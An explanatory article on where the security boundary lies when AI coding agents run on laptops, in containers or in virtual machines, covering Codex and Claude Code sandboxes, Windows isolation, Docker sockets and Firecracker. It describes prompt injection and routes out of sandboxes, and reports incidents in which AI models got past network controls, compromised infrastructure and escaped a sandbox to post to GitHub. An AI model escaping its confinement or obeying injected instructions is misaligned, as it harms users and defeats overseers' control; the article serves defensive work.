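# Running AI agents on laptops, virtual machines and Kubernetes clusters: the security boundary each provides

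## What an agent can reach from the computer it runs on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and receives their results. Programmers use agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software, and operations teams have begun to use them for some of the work of running servers. Agents commonly run on a developer's laptop, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers.

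An agent that can run commands can reach whatever its host (the machine and operating system it runs on) allows, which may include private files, stored passwords and other machines on the network. A security boundary is a barrier that software should be able to cross only by the routes its owner allows. This boundary is in a different place on a laptop, a virtual machine and a cluster.

### The loop, and whose permissions it uses

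The model only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program around it, the agent runtime, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex. The runtime combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the runtime carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

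In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the runtime runs it and adds the file's text to the next prompt, which also contains the user's request. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that anything a tool returns can influence the agent's next choice. The agent also picks its tools and their arguments as it runs, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand as they could review a fixed program.

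What the command can do depends on the account that runs it. On Linux, every process (a running program) carries numbers that identify a user and that user's groups. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and the network, and it checks those numbers when a process tries to open a file. A new process inherits copies of the numbers from the process that started it, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. If a developer called Alice opens a terminal and starts an agent, the terminal, the runtime and each command the runtime launches all carry Alice's number, and so do the test suites and installers that those commands launch. A few programs deliberately switch identity, but by default everything runs as Alice. The kernel keeps no record of whether Alice or a model chose the command.

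### The runtime and the generated code

Generated code means the commands and programs that the model writes. On Alice's laptop, with no special arrangements, generated code runs on the same machine and under the same account as the runtime, but the two can run on different machines. OpenAI builds one of its toolkits around this separation, and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the runtime the "harness" and the place where generated code runs the "compute".

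*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes a developer asking an agent on a laptop to run a short Python script. In the first pattern, the runtime stays on the laptop, gets the script from the model and sends it over the network to a rented sandbox (an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can reach). The script runs in the sandbox, and the runtime passes the printed result back to the model. If the script deletes everything it can find, the damage is limited to a disposable machine, and the API key for the model stays on the laptop. In the second pattern, the runtime also runs inside the sandbox, so the key has to be there too, where code written by the model can reach it.

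Isolating the generated code does not isolate the runtime, though. In the rented-sandbox example, the runtime still runs as Alice with access to her disk, and any other tool it offers the model may act there. Shipped products have this gap. Bolin explains that Codex's own sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, not tools added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching outside tools to an agent. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the host. Anthropic's other options put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary.

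Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design for its hosted agent service in which the runtime, session log, generated code and credentials all shared one container. A single successful manipulation of the model could expose the credentials, and whoever obtained them could start new sessions without restrictions. The engineers moved the runtime out of the container and put the credentials where generated code cannot reach them. The change also cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

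With the split, each command crosses a network, and Chase notes that the delays add up in work made of many small steps. Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs on a less obvious benefit of the split: tools can have more privileges than the shell. When the whole agent runs in one sandbox, that isn't possible, so giving the agent web search also gives generated code access to the web.

### Five kinds of reach

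An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, run or contact from where it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* lists files, credentials and network access as things generated code can use if its environment has them. An agent's reach also includes other processes, devices and anything that persists after the session ends.

An unrestricted agent on a laptop can read every project and document that the account it runs under can open, not only the project it is working on. Write access matters as much as read access because some files take effect later. A shell, for example, automatically runs its startup files each time it opens. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore treats blocking writes outside the project folder as mandatory and also recommends blocking reads there.

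Credentials are also usually files, or environment variables (named values that a process passes to the programs it starts). The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* points out that an operations engineer's machine usually holds cloud credentials, SSH keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens for code repositories. An agent with these credentials can affect production systems even if the laptop's defences have no flaw. Because credentials work from anywhere, a key copied out of a sandbox still works after the sandbox is deleted.

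Network reach covers egress, meaning traffic that leaves the environment. An agent can leak data this way or act on other people's systems, and the replies can bring in hostile code. Besides the public internet, an agent on an office laptop can often reach internal servers, and in a Kubernetes cluster every pod can talk to every other by default, according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*. An owner can limit egress with an allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. If the model is hosted, the prompts and the files the agent reads still go to the model's provider, and Anthropic reminds Claude Code users that no sandbox changes that.

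An agent may also be able to reach other processes and devices. A process running under Alice's user number can open her files and also send signals to her other programs, including the signal to stop. Background services on the same machine may accept commands from local programs. A common example is the Docker service, which starts and stops containers. Each sandbox that Cambridge's team is trying out has its own Docker service, so the agent cannot see or control the host's containers. The agent can also use a camera or graphics card if the operating system grants its account access.

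A sandbox that stays up for months collects downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached credentials and source code from finished projects, and NVIDIA warns that all of it would be available to an attacker who gets in later. Some of this persistence is deliberate. OpenAI's toolkit can save the state of the runtime, reconnect to an old sandbox, or start a new one from a snapshot of saved files, and it can keep "memory" files with lessons from earlier runs. This is useful when work has to pause for a person's approval, but a bad instruction saved to memory may still affect the agent days later. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session able to write to the agent's own configuration files can leave behind settings that run outside the sandbox at the next launch, so those files need particular care.

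### Which layers are shared

A computer is organized as a stack, with the hardware at the bottom, a kernel above it and the running programs on top. Two ordinary programs on Alice's laptop share the hardware, the kernel, her files and the network connection, and each has little to itself except its memory.

A container is a group of processes with a private view of files and network. Running two programs in separate containers hides their files from each other, but both programs still use the same kernel. If each program runs in its own virtual machine instead, each has its own kernel, but they still share the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. The hypervisor here includes the program that imitates disks and network cards for the virtual machines.

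A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers. Kubernetes' *Pods* specifies that containers in the same pod share a network address and can share storage, so they are less isolated from each other than two ordinary containers would be. Pods run on nodes, which are physical or virtual machines. Each node has its own kernel, which its pods normally share, but an operator can choose to give each pod a separate kernel.

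Real systems nest these layers. When a Kubernetes node is a virtual machine, its pods are containers inside that virtual machine. On a Mac, tools that depend on Linux containers run them inside a small Linux virtual machine, as *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports for several agent sandboxes. The word "container" therefore doesn't specify which kernel the container shares, or with whom.

Every program must make requests of the kernel, so a flaw in a shared kernel can let one program reach another. Writing for Google in *Exploring container security*, Allclair and Kaczorowski (2018) called the container a larger and more complex boundary than the hypervisor, with more potential vulnerabilities. They still counted it as a boundary, "albeit not a very strong one". People disagree about how much the difference matters for agents.

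### Where the harm comes from

An agent can do damage without an attacker. In describing the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions, Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, where the agent does more than the user wanted, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges the consequences. For example, it may believe that a resource exists only for testing when colleagues are using it. Podala Narasimha also describes feedback loops, in which an agent restarts a failing service, sees it fail and restarts it again.

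In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, a file in a downloaded project or a line in a server's log. The agent may follow these instructions as if its user had given them. Cambridge's guide says there is no reliable way to guarantee that an agent will never be steered like this, and OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to assume in their designs that people will try.

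Malicious packages can do harm even when the model behaves sensibly. Coding agents often install libraries that other people publish, because software projects depend on them. NVIDIA's security testers stress in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that installing a package can run code from it with the permissions of whoever installs it. The install command looks routine to the agent and to anyone watching. Models also sometimes invent package names, and Prasakis lists malware under such names among the risks.

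A boundary may also have to hold against the agent itself, if a capable agent works against its limits. In describing its classifier, Anthropic included the case of a model that pursues a goal of its own, but said it had not seen this in practice. OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The July tests involved reduced safeguards and a powerful research model, so they are a poor guide to how often an everyday coding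 assistant would do such a thing.

### Judging a boundary against a threat

Whether a boundary is good enough depends on which of these harms it has to stop. A virtual machine with unrestricted internet access and a copy of one project inside protects Alice's laptop very well against a script that deletes every file it can find. It does nothing to stop an injected instruction from sending the project's source code to a stranger, because Alice allowed the machine to connect to any address on the internet. A container with no network access would keep the source code from being sent out, but a kernel flaw could still expose the host.

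Careful designers therefore state the threat first. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary in full control of everything inside the sandbox, whatever the reason it turned hostile. The design must then protect the host from the sandbox and keep the sandbox from leaking data or attacking outsiders. Podala Narasimha also assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely, but trusts the central Kubernetes software and, depending on how strongly the operator has isolated the pod, the node's kernel. Someone who worries mostly about honest mistakes needs much less protection than either of these threat models requires.

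### Isolation and permission prompts

Many agents use a permission prompt to let the user decide whether a command runs, whereas isolation limits what the command can reach once it is running. If Alice's agent asks to run the project's tests, the prompt shows her the name of the test program but not what the tests will do, and the agent may have written them a minute earlier. NVIDIA notes that an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see what that command then launches. Limits that the operating system enforces also apply to the programs the command launches.

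People who approve dozens of permission prompts an hour may stop reading them, which NVIDIA counts as a risk in itself. Partly for that reason, automatic review is replacing the prompts. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic says the classifier checks single actions and is not an isolation boundary, and it still sees value in adding one for unattended runs. When the user has turned prompts off entirely, Anthropic advises always running the whole process inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox.

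Isolation does not check whether a command is sensible, so an agent with write access to a single folder can still wreck the files in it.

People who run agents disagree about where the main boundary should go. Some would keep the agent on the developer's laptop and let the operating system confine it, because people may actually use a limit that takes little effort. Prasakis and others prefer a separate virtual machine, so that hostile code runs on a kernel the host does not depend on. Podala Narasimha argues for Kubernetes pods, where an organisation can set identity, permissions and network rules for all its agents in one place. Others would not rely on any single boundary. They can cite Allclair and Kaczorowski, who described how Google aimed for at least two boundaries that must both fail before anything gets across.

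## The case for the developer's laptop with operating-system limits

The makers of coding agents mostly start from the way programmers already work. Alice's project is a folder on her laptop with unfinished changes in it, and building it depends on compilers, downloaded packages and settings she has collected over years. An agent working in that folder can run her tests and edit her files directly. An agent on another machine needs a copy of the project and a second set of tools, and someone has to bring the results back. On this view, the agent should stay on the laptop, and the operating system should restrict each command it starts.

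Supporters add that many people would otherwise have no boundary. Wiesen, who works at OpenAI, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before the company built the sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read a file, or let Codex run everything without asking. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts*, saying that users can set the permitted folders and network hosts without having to run a container.

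Without limits, the agent can access everything Alice can. Besides her SSH keys and cloud credentials, that often includes the configuration that lets her control a Kubernetes cluster, and services that listen only on the laptop, such as a test database or a debugger. These services often require no password, because their developers expected only local programs to connect. Defenders of the laptop accept all this, but argue that the operating system can block a command's dangerous access while the command still runs on the laptop.

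### How macOS and Linux confine a command

macOS includes a framework called Seatbelt, which Vaughan (2026) classes as mandatory access control in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*. This means that its rules apply on top of ordinary file permissions, and a restricted program cannot loosen those rules, even for files its user owns.

Suppose the model asks Codex to run Alice's test suite. Codex turns its current settings into a policy, a short script specifying where the command may write and whether it may use the network. It then passes the policy and the command to `sandbox-exec`, a program that comes with macOS. `sandbox-exec` applies the policy to itself before replacing itself with the test program, so the tests never run without limits. The kernel then checks the policy whenever the tests try to open a file or a connection. If they try to write outside the project, the kernel returns an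 error, Codex adds it to the prompt, and the model can try something else or ask for permission. According to OpenAI, Codex won't run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy.

Linux has no single equivalent, so Codex and Claude Code combine several kernel features. Both rely mainly on bubblewrap, a small program that gives one command a private view of the disk. Codex uses it to make the whole disk read-only, then make the project folder writable, and finally make a few folders inside the project read-only again. Every file keeps its usual path, so compilers and package managers can still find their files. bubblewrap builds this view from namespaces, the kernel feature that also gives containers their private view of files and network. A confined command is therefore much like a container holding Alice's own files, and like a container, it shares the laptop's kernel.

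Another feature, seccomp, filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel for anything it cannot do itself. Codex uses seccomp to block network connections. Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace with no link to the laptop's network. It can also use seccomp to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, but this is optional.

Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the disk by path, without setting up a private view. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI has since made bubblewrap the default and kept Landlock as a fallback. Bubblewrap can keep a folder read-only inside a writable one, which Codex needs for its protected folders. But it usually needs user namespaces, which let an ordinary user set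 up private views. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict these namespaces until an administrator makes an exception.

On both systems, when a restricted process starts another process, the kernel applies the same limits to the new one. If the agent installs a package, the package manager starts the package's install script, and the script may start a program of its own. All of them can write only to the project and the temporary folders. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit the limits, and gives this as the reason Codex can run routine commands without stopping to ask for approval.

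The same property helps against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists what a hijacked Claude Code still could not do from the shell, such as edit Alice's startup files, replace system programs or send data to an unapproved server. Anthropic claimed there that the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure", but now writes in its documentation that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

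### The sandbox OpenAI built for Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows had nothing comparable to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It did have three isolation tools that looked promising, and the reasons for rejecting them show what people who favor running agents on laptops want from a security boundary.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits applications that can declare in advance exactly what they need. Nobody could write that declaration for Codex, because it starts shells, Git, Python, build tools and any other program the model calls.

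Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh desktop that disappears when the session ends. Wiesen calls it "a much stronger box" but turned it down because Codex has to act on the user's real working copy of the code with their real tools. A throwaway desktop would need its own setup and some bridge to the host. Windows Home also lacks the feature, so many users could not have run it.

Windows also assigns integrity levels, such as low, medium and high, to processes and files, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher level than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project folder as low, without administrator rights. This would have protected the rest of the disk from Codex, but it would also have let every other low-integrity process on the laptop, which Windows treats as less trustworthy, write to Alice's source code.

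So the Codex team built its own sandbox. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier (SID), and each file has an access control list (ACL) that lists which SIDs may read or change it. A program can create a SID that belongs to no user. The first version of the sandbox created one called `sandbox-write`, gave it write access to the project folder, and explicitly denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in that folder. Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the record of identity that a Windows process carries. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one SID on a short list in the token have permission to make it.

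That list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, the group that covers all users. A command could therefore change a file in the project, where both checks succeed, but not one in Alice's documents folder, where only the first succeeds. Because Everyone is on the list, a folder that any user may write to passes both checks wherever it is. OpenAI's setup guide, *Windows*, tells users to correct such folders when Codex warns about them.

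Blocking the network was harder because the team wanted a sandbox that needed no administrator, and normally only an administrator can change Windows Firewall rules. The team settled for environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, plus dummy SSH tools that Windows would find before the real ones. Git and package installers mostly follow such settings, so their connections failed and Codex could ask the user what to do. A program that opens its own connection ignores the variables. Wiesen therefore calls the block "advisory" and notes that many harmless programs would also have bypassed it because of how their networking code works.

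The aim was to block all outbound traffic from one group of processes and leave everyone else's alone. Adding firewall rules to the existing design would not have achieved this, because they match on a user, program, port or address, not on an invented SID in a token's list. A rule for Alice's account would have cut off Alice herself. A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed Git and Python when Codex started them, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the laptop. Port rules could not have separated the group's traffic from everyone else's.

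The solution was to run the commands under a separate user account. In the current design, which OpenAI calls the elevated sandbox, an administrator approves a setup step that creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the offline account, however a program tries to connect. The design keeps the write-restricted token, so the limits on writing are much the same as before.

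The change complicated how Codex launches commands. Codex runs as Alice and could not reliably start a restricted process under another account, so it starts a small helper program as the sandbox user. The helper then builds the restricted token and launches the command. Codex also has to store the new accounts' passwords, which it encrypts and keeps where those accounts cannot read them.

The new accounts also could not read Alice's files, because by default one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, where most personal files are. Even simple commands would have failed. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever Alice can read, so the setup program grants the accounts access to her profile folder, the Windows folder and the installed programs. A separate account would have hidden Alice's private files without extra work, but OpenAI gave that up for compatibility.

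OpenAI kept the first version as a fallback called "unelevated". Codex uses it when the user declines the administrator prompt, or when company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes. A tightly managed corporate laptop can therefore end up with the weaker network block.

Wiesen's complaint about Windows was fair when OpenAI designed its sandbox, but it is now out of date because Microsoft has supplied some of what was missing. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let an agent's developer set a file and network policy that Windows enforces. "Process isolation" is meant for coding agents and keeps commands in the user's own environment. "Session isolation" gives the agent its own account and isolates it from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's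 AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that MXC had become generally available. Codex has accepted MXC as an optional Windows sandbox since August, according to a list of source-code changes compiled by Navigara.

### What a sandboxed command may do by default

Codex and Claude Code confine commands in similar ways but have different default settings. The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Wiesen's account and Anthropic's current documentation. WSL2 is Microsoft's Linux environment inside Windows.

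| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Reading | Almost the whole disk | The whole disk, except certain denied folders |
| Writing | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder for that user, and folders the user adds |
| Read-only inside the project | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, editor settings, and `hooks` and `config` inside `.git` |
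| Network | Off | No approved hosts at first; each new host needs approval |
| Windows without WSL2 | Sandboxed | Not sandboxed |

Neither product hides the user's files from sandboxed commands unless the user asks it to. People tend to assume otherwise, so the rows on reading deserve the most attention. Anthropic states that the default lets commands read credential files and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. For example, a sandboxed command on Alice's laptop can print her SSH key, though it cannot alter it.

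The sandbox allows wide read access by default because development tools read libraries, caches and settings from all over the disk, and hiding too much would break ordinary builds. This default also makes sense while the network is closed, since a key that a command reads then goes no further than the model's provider. Wide read access becomes much riskier once Alice opens the network. Anthropic warns that without network isolation a compromised agent could send SSH keys out, and that without file isolation it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

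Codex has a setting that allows network access and a separate feature that restricts traffic to a list of permitted domains. If Alice allows network access but forgets to restrict the domains, her commands can connect to any address. In Claude Code, a command that tries to reach an unapproved host waits for Alice or, in auto mode, the classifier to decide whether to allow it. If she has turned permission prompts off altogether, Claude Code allows the connection unless she has also set a strict allowlist.

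Claude Code sends approved traffic through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the laptop outside the sandbox and checks each requested hostname against the list. Commands find the proxy through the same kind of environment variables that OpenAI's first Windows version depended on. But here the kernel blocks every other route, so a program that ignores the variables cannot connect. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers don't use such proxies, so they cannot reach even an approved host. Developers who need them have to run them outside the sandbox, with full access.

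The products also treat Git differently. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only. A commit writes to that folder, so the agent needs approval to run it outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can cause other programs to run, so the agent can commit but can also damage the repository's history.

### What runs outside the per-command sandbox

Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run in the agent runtime, outside the sandbox, and permission rules control which files they can access. Anthropic reasons that path rules are enough because these tools do not start arbitrary programs. But if Alice adds her SSH folder to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, shell commands can no longer read it, while the built-in Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the folder is safer, because Claude Code applies it to both the Read tool and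 the sandbox.

MCP servers and hooks are separate programs with Alice's full access. For instance, an MCP server that queries the company database has the password it needs and runs the queries the model requests. Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool call if the tool is labeled destructive, so this protection depends on the tool's author labeling it correctly.

Screen control is even further outside the sandbox. Claude Code opens applications and moves the pointer on Alice's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. GitHub (2026) set the same limit for its Copilot agent, whose local sandbox uses MXC and covers only shell commands. The user enables it inside a session, and GitHub describes it as groundwork for broader isolation.

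Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to settings files, hook folders and lists of MCP servers, even when the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Otherwise, a planted hook would run outside the sandbox at the next launch.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate tool, closes the gaps by applying the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to an entire process. A user can start Claude Code, or any other program, inside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the limits then also cover Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic accepts the runtime for unattended work but does not consider the per-command sandbox sufficient.

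The wrapper takes some care to set up because it starts with the network blocked and almost nothing writable. The user has to permit the project folder, a temporary folder, the address of the model's provider and, usually, Anthropic's sign-in sites. Claude Code also needs to write to its own settings folder, so a session could again plant a hook that runs in a later one. The wrapper automatically blocks writes to the most dangerous of these files, but the user has to deny the others. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds its list of protected files at launch, so it does not protect the hooks of a repository that the agent downloads during the session.

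Another drawback of wrapping everything together is that the login to the model sits inside the same boundary as the generated code, as in Chase's second pattern. Anthropic still describes the tool as a research preview.

### Development containers

Some developers run the agent on their laptop inside a development container, or dev container. This is a Docker container that a code editor starts and manages, with the project folder mounted from the host. The compilers and other tools run inside it too.

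A container's main advantage over Seatbelt or bubblewrap, as Codex and Claude Code use them by default, is that the agent can read less. A per-command sandbox lets the agent read the whole disk except for what it blocks, while a container has its own small file system, which doesn't include Alice's home folder unless someone attaches it. This is less convenient for Alice because the agent edits her real project with the container's tools rather than her own. Teams often accept this readily because they can keep the container's definition in the repository and give everyone the same environment.

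Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and it considers a configuration like this suitable for running Claude Code without permission prompts. OpenAI's example also has a firewall with an allowlist, and it includes bubblewrap so that Codex can confine each command inside the container too. However, Docker's own restrictions can block the kernel features that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and switching off Codex's sandbox inside it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including the Codex login, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

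On a Linux laptop, a dev container normally shares the laptop's kernel. On macOS and Windows, it shares the kernel of the Linux virtual machine in which Docker runs containers. On Alice's Mac, a container that exploited a kernel flaw would therefore take over the virtual machine rather than macOS. This is a real but limited advantage, because all her containers share that virtual machine and it has access to the folders she has attached from the Mac. It also wasn't designed as a boundary for agents, unlike the products that give each agent a microVM on the laptop.

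Attaching Docker's control socket to a dev container can undo most of this. Programs control Docker through this Unix socket, usually at `/var/run/docker.sock`, and developers sometimes attach it so that their tests can start a database in a second container. The service behind the socket normally has administrator rights on its own host. Any program that can send it requests can make it create a new container with any of that host's folders attached, and the service cannot detect that a request came from an agent that was supposed to stay inside the dev container. Anthropic warns that access to the socket "effectively grants access to the host system", and OpenAI counts such sockets among the "escape hatches" that users should open sparingly.

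The host here is the machine that runs the Docker service. On a Linux laptop, that is the laptop itself, so the agent gets access to everything on it. On a Mac, it is a helper virtual machine, so the agent gets access to that machine and every folder the Mac shares with it. Many people share their whole home folder. The advice not to expose the socket also applies to the per-command sandboxes. Docker's commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the usual fix is to let selected ones run outside it. Anthropic recommends keeping that exception as narrow as possible, because those commands run with the user's full access and may take instructions from a project file that the agent can edit.

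### Extra controls for a laptop

Someone who runs agents on a laptop should change the default read permissions first. Claude Code has a setting that denies shell commands access to the home folder and other places that hold user files, while leaving the project readable. Claude Code can also block named credential files and remove secrets from the environment before each command starts. On Linux, it can give the command a placeholder and let the proxy insert the real token in requests to approved hosts. Codex has permission profiles, still in beta, that can limit reading to the project and the system files that common tools need. They can also hide any file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

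Access to local services needs as much caution as access to the internet. Both products normally block a sandboxed command from connecting to other programs on the laptop, and each exception lets the command use whatever that program can do. On a Mac, one Claude Code setting lets an agent connect to a local development server, but it opens every port on the laptop. The agent could then act outside the sandbox through a debugger that accepts commands without a password.

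Users should also test the limits before they depend on them. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when its sandbox cannot start, and Anthropic's wrapper starts even if its settings file is missing, so a normal launch is little evidence that the limits are working. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to attempt a few forbidden actions, such as writing a file to the home folder. Typing the same command yourself doesn't test the limits, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's limits and, on a Mac, can log what the sandbox blocked.

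The agent can still damage the project itself by mistake, so OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control, where a bad edit would be hard to undo. Anthropic tells people who run agents unattended in its wrapper to afterwards review every path they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

Companies also have difficulty working out afterwards who did what. If the agent runs under Alice's account, a security tool that reports strange behaviour on her laptop cannot easily distinguish her actions from the model's. OpenAI handles this internally by comparing security alerts with Codex's logs, which record the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and any blocked connections. An AI system makes a first assessment, and OpenAI's security staff review it. MXC's session isolation deals with the problem in the operating system by giving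 the agent its own account and recording its activity under that account.

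## The case for a separate virtual machine

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and the restricted accounts on Windows rely on the laptop's kernel to confine a command, so a flaw in that kernel could let the command escape. People who favor virtual machines want to give potentially hostile software its own kernel.

Suppose Alice's agent installs a malicious package that exploits a kernel flaw. If the agent runs in a container on her Linux laptop, the package could take over the laptop. If it runs in a virtual machine, the package takes over the guest (the simulated computer and the software on it), which Alice can delete and replace. To reach her laptop, the attacker would need a second flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the parts of the host's kernel that the hypervisor uses.

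Cloud companies accepted this argument before anyone applied it to agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service called Lambda that runs short programs on demand for hundreds of thousands of customers. Lambda originally used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why AWS gave up the containers. A container's security depends heavily on blocking system calls, and each blocked call may break a program that needs it. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Lambda's customers can upload any Linux program, so AWS could not block many calls. Programs in a virtual machine can use every feature of the guest's kernel because the host's security does not depend on that kernel.

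Coding agents are just as unpredictable, and they often need to start containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that ordinary containers suit them badly because running Docker inside a container requires elevated privileges that weaken the container's isolation. Docker sells an alternative, Docker Sandboxes, but the technical point is sound. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can act as administrator inside the virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* says the company relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on user accounts within the guest.

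It is less certain how much a virtual machine improves on the laptop's built-in limits. Prasakis considers a microVM stronger than a container but leaves open whether it is stronger than Seatbelt. A program confined by Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a policy on what the program may do, so which is stronger depends on the threat.

### How the processor separates guest from host

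If a guest's kernel had a normal kernel's control over the real computer's memory and devices, it could read everything on the machine.

Processor features such as Intel's VT-x solve this by adding a separate mode for guests. The guest's kernel runs directly on the processor and manages its own programs, but the host controls a second layer of memory mapping. The processor translates every address the guest treats as physical through this layer, which maps only to memory the host has assigned to the guest. Alice's browser and SSH keys may be in the same memory chips, but the guest has no address for them.

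The guest also needs a disk and a network card, which the host has to imitate. On a Linux host, a part of the kernel called KVM manages the processor's guest mode, and an ordinary program called a virtual machine monitor (VMM) imitates the devices. When a program in the guest reads a file, the guest's kernel finds which blocks of its virtual disk hold the data and requests them. The processor pauses the guest and hands control to KVM, which passes the request to the VMM. The VMM reads the matching part of a large file on the host, copies the data into the guest's memory and lets the guest continue.

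The program in the guest may have made dozens of different system calls, but the host handled only a request for some disk blocks. The main security advantage of a virtual machine is that an attacker in the guest, even after breaking the guest's kernel, can try far fewer kinds of request against the host than against that kernel.

### What the hypervisor still exposes

The VMM handles requests from a guest that may be hostile, so each device it simulates adds code whose bugs the guest could exploit. QEMU, the VMM that many Linux systems use, can simulate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB controllers. Agache and colleagues report that it has more than 1.4 million lines of code, with another 120,000 in KVM. QEMU can also need up to 270 different system calls on the host, so an attacker who took control of it could then attack much of the host's kernel, unless the owner had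 also confined QEMU.

Shared folders expose more of the host than virtual disks do. The host serves a virtual disk by reading and writing numbered blocks, without needing to interpret the files in them. With a shared folder, it opens, renames and deletes real files at the guest's request, so the security boundary also includes the host's file-handling code and the rules that keep the guest inside the folder.

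Many products also connect guest and host through a virtual socket, a direct channel that does not use the network. A program on the host reads the guest's messages and acts on them. If that program opens any file the guest names, the guest can reach the host's files even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

The guest also shares the processor with the host and with other guests. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to infer another program's data from small differences in timing. According to Agache and colleagues, no single layer can prevent all such attacks on existing processors, so AWS combines several measures, such as turning off the feature that lets one processor core run two programs at the same time. These attacks matter most on a cloud server that runs code for strangers. If Alice has shared too many of her laptop's folders with the guest, the agent can get her data more easily by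 reading them.

### Why Firecracker removes most devices

AWS kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker, a much smaller VMM that it released as open source in 2018. AWS designed it so that thousands of virtual machines could fit on one server, start quickly, run unmodified Linux programs at nearly normal speed, and be safe to run next to other customers' machines.

A Firecracker guest gets a disk, a network card, a serial port for text, and just enough of a keyboard controller to restart the machine. AWS left out graphics cards and any way to give the guest direct access to physical hardware, so Firecracker doesn't suit an agent that needs a graphics processor, and it can't start Windows. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code in Rust, a language designed to prevent many common memory errors.

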